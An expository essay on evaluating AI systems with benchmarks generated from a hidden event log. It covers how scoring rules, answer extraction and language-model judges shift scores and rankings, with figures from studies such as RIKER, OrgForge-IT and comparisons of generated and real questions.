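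A text benchmark can make the same separation by keeping a true log and a recorded log, and writing its documents from the recorded one. Running the label rule on the recorded log and comparing the answers with the true log's labels would measure how many answers the recording errors change. Better extraction could not correct those answers, because the documents never contained the missing facts.

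## Scoring free-text answers against an exact key

A label computed from the hidden event log is exact, but a system rarely answers with the label alone. If asked about order 17, it may write a paragraph about who approved what, and a scorer must decide whether that paragraph means "violation". The scorer can get this wrong even if the label is right and the system interpreted every email correctly.

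Two simple rules show the difficulty. One accepts a response only if it is identical to the label apart from capitalization. The other accepts any response that contains the label.

| Response about order 17 | Correct? | Identical to the label | Contains the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Violation" | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| "Violation, because Ben had withdrawn" | Yes | Rejects | Accepts |
| "The company shouldn't have paid" | Yes | Rejects | Rejects |
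| "This was not a violation" | No | Rejects | Accepts |

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such choices matter on eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions. The study tested ten models with each benchmark's original procedure and then with one procedure for all eight. Nine of the ten models moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark, although the questions and labels stayed the same. Some of that movement came from changes to prompts and model settings, so the study also isolated the effect of scoring by applying different scoring rules to the same saved responses.

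### Forced choices

Answers chosen from a fixed list, such as "violation", "no violation" and "not paid", are the easiest to score, but a system can get some right by guessing. If it finds the correct answer to a share p of the questions and picks at random among k options for the rest, it scores p + (1 − p)/k on average. When p is 60%, the average score is 80% with two options and 70% with four.

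The options can also give the answer away. Explaining the $200 credit on Acme's invoice is much easier if one of the four options mentions the Redis outage. According to *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), models do considerably worse when they have to write the answer themselves, even on benchmarks that looked nearly solved, and the ranking of the leading models changes.

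A program still has to find the model's choice in the response. On one benchmark in the cybersecurity audit, a model often repeated the list of options, and the scorer took the first letter it found, which could be the "A" at the top of that list. Another benchmark limited answers to five tokens, but the service running GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests failed. The software saved the error messages as answers, and a few contained the right letter by chance, so GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

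Some benchmarks avoid parsing a model's answer by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the options. On RedSage-Bench, this method raised Gemma-4's score from 45.7% to 86.6% but lowered Qwen3.6's from 85.9% to 59.2%. Berriche and colleagues don't consider either method better in general.

### Typed fields and tolerances

A benchmark can instead have the system fill in a form with typed fields, such as an amount, a date and a list of names. A program then compares numbers by value, so "$200" and "200.00" match.

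Numbers may need a tolerance for rounding, but a wide one also accepts answers produced by wrong reasoning. With a tolerance of 25%, the scorer would accept any credit from $150 to $250 for Acme, including the $160 that a system gets by counting elapsed hours instead of calendar days. A benchmark author can run plausible wrong versions of the label rule on the log and set the tolerance narrow enough to reject their answers. Counts, such as the number of Vera's foreign trips, need no tolerance.

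Answers that are lists need a rule for partial credit. One cybersecurity benchmark has 927 questions with several correct options and gives credit only for the complete set. Eight models chose a single option on 10% to 33% of these questions and scored zero on them, even when that option was correct. The general instructions asked for the correct "answers", but the wording of some questions implied only one. Zero may be the right score for a system that names one of three affected customers, but the question should make clear that the answer must include all of them.

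The scorer also needs a rule for fields it can't read. On one task in the audit, Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct. The benchmark's own program ignored the other 998 and reported a score of 100%. Counting them as wrong gives 0.2%. Neither figure is a good measure of Gemma-4's ability on the task, since it scored 70.9% under the consistent procedure. Publishing the share of unreadable answers beside the score would have exposed the problem.

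### Matching strings

Roig scores RIKER entirely by fixed rules, partly because earlier research had documented 12 biases in language-model judges. Each question specifies one of four kinds of comparison:

- Names and yes/no answers must match exactly.
- The program extracts numbers and ignores differences in formatting.
- It compares lists as sets, so order doesn't matter.
- Some structured answers have several known equivalent forms, and any of them counts.

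Questions include instructions such as "Reply with only the number" or a request to mark the final answer. The same response therefore always gets the same score, and anyone with the saved responses can recompute the results without paying for a judge.

But a correct answer in a form the author didn't foresee scores zero every time. The score also partly measures whether a model follows the format instructions.

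RedSage-Bench shows how large this effect can be. Its software applies three scoring rules to each response, and its makers don't designate any as official. The scores below all come from the same responses.

| Model | Response is identical to the label | Response starts with the label | Pattern search finds the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 90.7% | 90.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.5% | 91.3% | 91.0% |
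| Llama-3.3 | 61.3% | 85.8% | 85.1% |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 10.8% | 86.0% | 85.3% |
| Primus-Merged | 0.3% | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-OSS | 0.1% | 0.1% | 25.5% |

Llama-3.3 and RedSage-Qwen3 score almost the same under the second rule but differ by 50 points under the first. Primus-Merged often gave the correct letter and then kept writing, which the first rule doesn't allow. The top-ranked model also changes with the rule, though the margin for first place is tiny.

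Scoring is also harder when one thing has several names. APT28 and Fancy Bear are the same hacking group, and a scorer with only one of those names in its key will reject a correct answer that uses the other. One benchmark's lenient rule also gives credit for related groups, which raised Qwen3.6's score from 32% to 62%. Aliases are easier to handle in a generated world, because the generator invents every name and can store the alternatives. But it can't list every way to word a conclusion, such as that the company shouldn't have paid.

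### A model that extracts the final answer

A language model can handle varied wording better than a pattern can. It reads the response and returns only the final answer, which a program compares with the label.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, studied models that reach a correct answer and then reason their way to a wrong one. They cut the reasoning off at many points and made the model answer each time, so the answers came in many forms. To extract them, they replaced each benchmark's own search patterns with a small model, Qwen3-4B. They gave it only the response, not the label, which is a sensible precaution because an extractor given the expected answer "violation" might report it even when the response never reaches a conclusion.

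Extraction is hardest when a response contains several candidate answers. In one example from Berriche and colleagues, Llama-3.3 was asked to identify a type of software flaw. It named the correct type, then discussed others and contradicted itself without settling on one. The right extraction is "none", but a program searching for the label would have marked the response correct. An extractor can also improve the answer it is supposed to copy, for instance by correcting a sum. Berriche and colleagues therefore instruct the extracting model not to correct or infer anything.

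Running a second extractor over the same responses shows how much the results depend on the choice of extractor. Caldarella and colleagues did this for one model on one benchmark, using the newer Qwen3.5-4B as the second extractor. The verdicts on the final answers hardly changed, though both extractors come from the same model family.

### Language-model judges

Some answers, such as the cause of Acme's credit, are explanations with no short form to extract. A language-model judge receives the question, the response and a reference answer, which the hidden log can supply, and decides whether the response is correct. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* reports that recent models do this well. It found that judging with a reference answer was a more accurate measure of a model's ability to write answers than multiple choice or judging without a reference.

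A judge can still be far too lenient. In the LoCoMo audit, Penfield Labs had GPT-4o mini, the judge in published LoCoMo evaluations, grade an on-topic but deliberately wrong answer to every question. With its usual prompts, GPT-4o mini accepted 62.81% of these answers.

The judge caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but it accepted nearly two thirds of vague answers that identified the topic and gave none of the details. For order 17, such an answer might be "There were some changes to the approval that week". A memory system that finds the right conversation but retrieves nothing useful from it will tend to write answers like this.

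Real systems make a different mixture of mistakes, so 62.81% is not the share of wrong answers accepted in published results. GPT-4o mini is also a small, old model. Berriche and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to extract and grade answers in a single step. People agreed with it on all 80 randomly sampled decisions, and it was right on 113 of 120 decisions chosen to be difficult. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with 99.6% of its verdicts, but about 85% of the grading involved multiple-choice answers, and agreement on free text can be much lower.

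### One judge for every system

Benchmark authors often use the same judge for every system and expect its errors to cancel. Let p be a system's true accuracy, α the share of its wrong answers that the judge accepts, and β the share of its correct answers that the judge rejects. Then

score = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α

If α and β are the same for two systems with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the gap between their scores is

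(p₁ − p₂)(1 − α − β)

The better system still scores higher on average as long as α + β is less than 1, although the gap shrinks. But α and β can depend on how a system writes. The next table applies the LoCoMo judge's rates to two invented systems, with α = 0.11 for specific errors and 0.628 for vague ones, and assumes that the judge accepts every correct answer.

| System | True accuracy | Score if its wrong answers are specific | Score if they are vague |
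|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 82.2% | 92.6% |
| B | 70% | 73.3% | 88.8% |

A beats B when both systems make the same kind of error. If A's errors are specific and B's are vague, B wins by 88.8% to 82.2%, although the judge and its prompt are the same for both. Answer length, or the way a system declines to answer, could have a similar effect.

With a hidden log, an author can measure α for each style before testing any system. The author can take answers that the log shows to be wrong, such as "no violation" for order 17, write brief, long, precise and vague versions of them, and count how many of each the judge accepts.

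### Spencer's answers under a second judge

Spencer used Claude Sonnet 5 to judge every memory system's answers, then had DeepSeek V3.2 judge 8,985 of them again. The two judges agreed on 87.9% of these. DeepSeek was much stricter, rejecting 1,029 answers that Sonnet accepted and accepting only 54 that Sonnet rejected.

The layered system, which combines a graph of facts with a summary, scores highest of the memory systems on the short histories.

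| System | Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the full history | 97.9% | 93.0% | 4.9 points |
| Layered | 96.8% | 84.5% | 12.3 points |
| Summary of limited size | 94.2% | 82.2% | 12.0 points |
| Graph of facts | 93.2% | 81.2% | 12.0 points |
| Search by meaning | 91.0% | 78.8% | 12.2 points |

Changing the judge shifts the scores of the four memory systems almost equally, so it barely affects comparisons among them, but it does affect how they compare with the model that reads the full history. With Sonnet as judge, that model and the layered system were statistically tied, while with DeepSeek the full-history model was clearly ahead. At the end of the nine-week histories, the layered system led by 93.2% to 88.9% under Sonnet but trailed by 80.2% to 84.0% under DeepSeek, although the second gap could be chance.

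DeepSeek may have penalized the memory systems' answers for their phrasing. Or those answers may have contained more small mistakes, which Sonnet did not penalize. The scores are consistent with either explanation.

The layered system's lead over the summary system (which Spencer calls the curated map) also became less certain. The test for this lead counts only the answers where one system was right and the other wrong. If the systems were equally good, each of these answers would be equally likely to favor either one. Under Sonnet they split 45 to 23, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance with probability p = 0.010. Under DeepSeek they split 88 to 69, giving p = 0.15. The lead barely shrank, from 22 answers to 19, but a lead of 19 among 157 answers is weaker evidence than a lead of 22 among 68. Both p-values are somewhat too low, because questions about the same invented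 person aren't independent.

Spencer's main finding, that the graph system overtakes the summary system as histories grow, held under both judges. Between week three and week nine, the graph system gained 17.3 points on the summary system with Sonnet as judge and 24.1 with DeepSeek. It gained for five of the six invented people under Sonnet and for all six under DeepSeek.

Neither judge is known to be right. In an informal check of about 200 of Sonnet's verdicts, Spencer found three errors. At that rate, Sonnet would be wrong on about 135 of the 8,985 answers, and most of DeepSeek's extra rejections would be mistakes. But an informal check can miss subtle errors that a strict judge catches, and Sonnet is from the same model family as the model that wrote the answers. Spencer plans to have people judge answers without seeing either verdict. They should also read some answers on which the judges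 agreed.

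## What scores on a generated world say about real documents

The hidden log is enough to establish that labels are correct, but even with a flawless scorer, a score only measures how a system handles one invented world. Someone who wants software to check a real company's payments needs to know how it will handle that company's files. A system could label every order at Ana and Ben's company correctly and still fail at a company where people approve purchases with a thumbs-up in a chat. Testing on real documents is the only way to find out whether the system's success carries over to them.

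### RIKER's results

In the main RIKER experiment, Roig put a whole collection of documents into the prompt and asked questions about it. The collections came in three sizes. Of the 33 models that took the smallest test, 24 also took the middle one and 11 the largest. These are four of the 11:

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 88.6% | 88.5% | 77.6% |
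| Qwen3-235B | 87.4% | 84.6% | 72.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 85.5% | 68.2% | 62.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 90.5% | 81.4% | 34.3% |

GLM-4.6 accepts 200,000 tokens but clearly can't use them well. Questions that required combining documents were also harder than questions about one. On the largest collection, Qwen3-Next answered 88.8% of the single-document questions and 59.6% of those that needed several documents.

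RIKER's questions about nonexistent people and missing clauses test whether a model invents an answer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open-weight models this way, using 172 billion tokens. The lowest rate of invented answers was 1.19% at 32,000 tokens, 3.19% at 128,000 and 10.25% at 200,000. The median model invented answers about 25% of the time at 32,000 tokens. These are best cases, since Roig reports each model's rate at the setting that suited it best.

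A model that is good at finding facts may still often make up answers when a fact is missing. GLM-4.5-Air and Llama 3.1 70B both answered 90 to 91% of single-document questions correctly at 32,000 tokens, but GLM-4.5-Air made up answers to 3.4% of the questions about missing facts, and Llama to 49.5%.

The two studies' results differ sharply for one model, Qwen3-Next, which invented 40.9% of its answers at 32,000 tokens in the first study and 7.04% in the second. The published percentages fit 11 trick questions in the first study and 126 in the second, each asked eight times. Asking 11 questions eight times gives 88 answers but only 11 chances to find out what fools a model. In the first study, Roig also blames the small number of questions. For the second, Roig picked the best temperature (a setting for how randomly a model chooses its words) for each model, but found that temperature usually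 had only a small effect on these rates.

The stronger models' scores changed by no more than 2.5 points across Roig's four regenerated collections. Roig takes this as evidence that RIKER measures ability and not the quirks of one collection. The stable scores do rule out quirks tied to particular names and dates. But all four collections used the same templates and kinds of question, so a quirk in a template would affect all of them and leave the scores just as stable.

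### A ranking that reversed

Spencer tested memory systems on the same six invented people after three, six and nine weeks of history.

| System | Week 3 | Week 6 | Week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of limited size | 81.2% | 79.6% | 78.4% |
| Graph of facts | 75.9% | 79.0% | 90.4% |
| Layered | 80.2% | 85.8% | 93.2% |
| Search by meaning | 75.3% | 68.8% | 74.7% |

Spencer attributes the reversal to the summary system discarding old facts. On questions about the earliest weeks, the system's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 72.2%, while a model that read the full history answered 160 of 162 correctly.

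Forgetting explains the summary system's decline, but that decline accounts for only 2.8 points of the 17.3-point reversal between the two systems. The other 14.5 points came from the graph system's improvement, which forgetting can't explain.

Each percentage in the table covers 324 answers about only six people, so the answers aren't independent. Spencer therefore also ran a test that uses one number per person: how far the gap between the two systems moved from week three to week nine. If the length of the history made no difference, each person's number would be equally likely to be positive or negative. Six people give 2⁶ = 64 combinations of signs, and two of them (all positive and all negative) are as extreme as possible. The smallest p-value the test can produce is therefore

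2 / 64 ≈ 0.031

The p-value reached this minimum with DeepSeek as judge. With Sonnet, one person's number was exactly zero and p was 0.063. A bigger swing could not have lowered the DeepSeek p-value, but including more people could have, since the minimum with eight people is 2/256, or about 0.008.

Real users would probably see some version of this effect, because any memory of fixed size eventually has to drop something. When the effect appears and how large it is depend on how much people write and how often they ask about old events. In Spencer's benchmark, one question in six is about the earliest weeks, and nobody knows whether that matches real use. Spencer also used only one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to answer the questions.

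### Ten models and three insiders

*OrgForge-IT* simulates 51 days at a company where three employees misuse their access or handle it carelessly. The tested models read 2,904 records, 106 of which come from this misconduct. Some of the misconduct can be detected only by connecting records across people and days, or by noticing that expected activity is missing. A model first flags employees for investigation and then gives a verdict on each one.

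Exact labels don't make this a large test. The main results cover only two of the three insiders, because the third leaves a single incriminating record and the flagging stage requires two signals. The score is F1, which combines the share of insiders found with the share of accusations that are correct. All ten models found both insiders, so their scores depend only on w, the number of innocent people they accused:

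F1 = 4 / (4 + w)

| Innocent people accused | F1 | Models when flagging | Models at the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 1 | 0 |
| 39 | 0.09 | 1 | 0 |

Eight models tied at 0.80 at each stage, but two members of that group changed between flagging and the verdict. Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 rose to 1.00, and the two models that had flagged the most innocent people rose to 0.80.

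The whole difference between verdict scores of 0.80 and 1.00 comes from one employee, whose account an insider had misused. Devstral and Opus identified him as a victim, while the other eight models treated him as a suspect. Flynt suggests that this ability depends on a model's size, since Opus has it and the smaller Claude models don't. The models' written reasons show a real difference in how they handled this case, but one case isn't enough to establish a general ability.

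Suppose that, over many such incidents, one model would clear the victim 60% of the time and another 40%. On a single incident, the better model would score higher 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and the worse one 16% (0.4 × 0.4). Otherwise they would tie. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level would require about 95 separate incidents. A generator can produce that many easily, which is an advantage of this kind of benchmark, but Flynt's comparison uses one simulation.

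Very large differences between models are visible even here. In records from before any misconduct began, Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39 of 48 innocent employees, while most other models flagged one.

### Fields that may give the answer away

The records in *OrgForge-IT* don't contain the labels, but they have other fields that hint at them. Some link a record to the earlier event that explains it or give the day a longer sequence began. Others indicate that no related activity should be expected. For order 17, the equivalent would be a payment notice with a field reading "approval withdrawn on day 3". The test software also uses some of these links to choose which extra records a model receives.

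All ten models solved both of the scored scenarios that involve connecting scattered records, although Flynt designed them to be difficult. The models may be very good at this, or the fields may have made the connections for them. Flynt could find out by deleting the fields and rerunning the models. Another test would be to write a short program that accuses anyone whose records contain the fields. If the program found the insiders, a model could find them without much reasoning. The paper reports neither test.

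### Tidy worlds and the generator's habits

Telling fields can make a generated world easier than a real one, and so can people who are too tidy. Spencer acknowledges that the invented users are tidier than real ones and that the generator could have written messier text.

Regenerating the documents from a new seed is the usual defence against memorisation, but Roig warns that it offers "little to no protection" if the generator has too few templates and names. If a developer trained a system on thousands of generated leases, it would learn where the template puts the rent, and a new seed would change the amount but not its position.

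Using several writing models and sets of templates for the same log is a better defence against habits of style. Part of what Seeth and colleagues' extractors learned seemed to be the style of the models that wrote their training reports. An author can check whether the ranking of the tested systems holds on text from a writer that none of them trained on.

Changing the writer that turns the log into documents does not fix unrealistic patterns in the log itself. If only the person who gave an approval ever withdraws it in the generated company, no email will describe a manager overruling an employee's approval. The benchmark's author has to learn from real companies that this happens and add it to the generator.

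### Generated questions and real ones

Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, compared 1,851 generated questions with 322 that students had wanted answered. They measured how often a search tool's top five results included the right page. Both sets of questions were for a chatbot at a Warsaw university faculty and used the same real documents.

| Search method | Generated questions | Students' questions | Seconds per question |
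|---|---|---|---|
| By meaning, ChromaDB | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
| By meaning, Qdrant | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
| By meaning and keyword, Qdrant | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |

The method that did best on the generated questions had no advantage on the students' questions and was the slowest. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, long enough for keyword matching to help, while the students' questions averaged 6.8 words and included ones like "Timetable?". The students' scores cover only the 165 questions that had a fixed source page, so the gap between 52.7% and 54.5% is three questions, too small to show that the ranking reversed. Always returning the five pages that students needed most often would also have scored 54.5%.

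The other 157 student questions (49%) had no single fixed page to find, often because they needed live or personal information. None of the generated questions had this problem. In RIKER, about 10% of questions have no answer in the documents. That share can decide which model looks better. If a model answers a share g of the answerable questions correctly, and invents answers to a share h of the unanswerable ones, its accuracy when a share u has no answer is

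(1 − u)g + u(1 − h)

The next table applies this to two models' best results at 32,000 tokens in Roig's follow-up, leaving out questions that need several documents.

| Model | g | h | Accuracy at u = 10% | Accuracy at u = 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.7% | 28.1% | 94.2% | 84.6% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 91.5% | 3.4% | 92.0% | 94.0% |

The models swap ranks once about 18% of the questions have no answer. These figures are only an illustration, because students' unanswerable questions differ from RIKER's questions about people who don't exist. Still, a benchmark with perfect labels could rank the wrong model first because its mix of questions was unrealistic.

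van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, compared whole rankings. They scored question-answering systems on about 100 generated and 100 human questions for each of four real document collections. To compare the two rankings, they used Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. When the systems differed only in how they searched, τ averaged 0.67 to 0.84 on three common measures of answer quality. The comparison included four such systems, which make six pairs, so a τ of 0.67 corresponds to five pairs in the same order and one reversed. When the systems used different language models, the rankings often disagreed, and some values of τ were negative.

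One possible reason is that GPT-4o wrote the generated questions and answers, and its style may have favoured some of the models. The search comparison was also easier to get right, because retrieving more text usually helped on both sets. Each comparison had only four or five systems, and van Elburg and colleagues didn't test whether the values could be due to chance.

Both studies used real documents and generated only the questions. A hidden-log benchmark generates the documents too, so its rankings could be wrong for more reasons. Ranking the same systems on a generated company and a real one would test directly whether the rankings hold for real documents. Spencer leaves a study of real users to future work, and Roig notes that nobody has replicated the rates of invented answers with another method.

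### Is success on RIKER necessary?

Roig claims that a system that can't extract known facts from RIKER's generated documents "will fail on real documents", but that a high score doesn't guarantee success on real ones.

This holds only if the generated task is easier than the real one in every way that matters to the system. Generated tasks seem easier on average. The systems that van Elburg and colleagues tested did consistently worse on human questions, and Kucia and Gawlik found lower scores on students' questions in six of the seven largest categories that both sets shared.

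The seventh category, class schedules, is a counterexample. It was the students' most common topic. Students typed a few broad words that matched the main schedule page, while the generated questions were so elaborate that they led the search to the wrong results. Someone who rejected a search tool for failing the generated questions might have rejected one that worked for students.

The same could happen with RIKER. A model that miscounts leases across 637 documents in one prompt might do well in an office where a search tool gives it one lease at a time. Another might read the leases correctly but lose points for ignoring the required answer format. RIKER also has no passing score, so it's unclear how low a score shows that a system can't extract facts. A score of 84% might be enough for a search assistant but far too low for an audit.

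I think a very low score is a good reason not to trust a system with similar real work. Granite-4-Tiny invented answers to 96.3% of RIKER's trick questions at 128,000 tokens, and I can't think of anything about real leases that would stop it from doing the same. But a lead of a few points on RIKER is weak evidence that a model would read real leases better.

### Who decides what counts as correct

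Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in *Position* that every ground truth is a human construction. Even measurements depend on people's choices of instruments and categories. In one of their examples, researchers trained a program to sort the surface of Mars into 14 kinds of terrain, and it was right 74% of the time. A new version with five broader kinds was right 92% of the time. Which set of categories is correct depends on what people want to use the map for. In another example, a well-known mushroom dataset counts species of unknown edibility as poisonous, and its users can no longer tell which ones those were.

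The argument includes synthetic data, even though researchers sometimes call it "known truth". For a hidden event log, I think the argument is right about the benchmark author's choices but not about the facts. If the log records that Ben withdrew his approval on day 3, then he did, and no further evidence could show otherwise. But the author chose which events could happen and which questions to ask, and decided that a withdrawal takes effect immediately.

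Nor does the argument make every label equally good. Under the rule for order 17, a program that ignores withdrawals is simply wrong.

Högberg and colleagues recommend building several ground truths for the same problem and comparing the results. This is expensive when experts have to label everything again, but with a hidden log the author only has to write another rule and run it on the same events. For Acme's $200 credit, the author could write two versions of the contract, one counting calendar days and the other elapsed hours, and test every system on both. If the two versions rank the systems differently, the original ranking depended on how the author chose to count.
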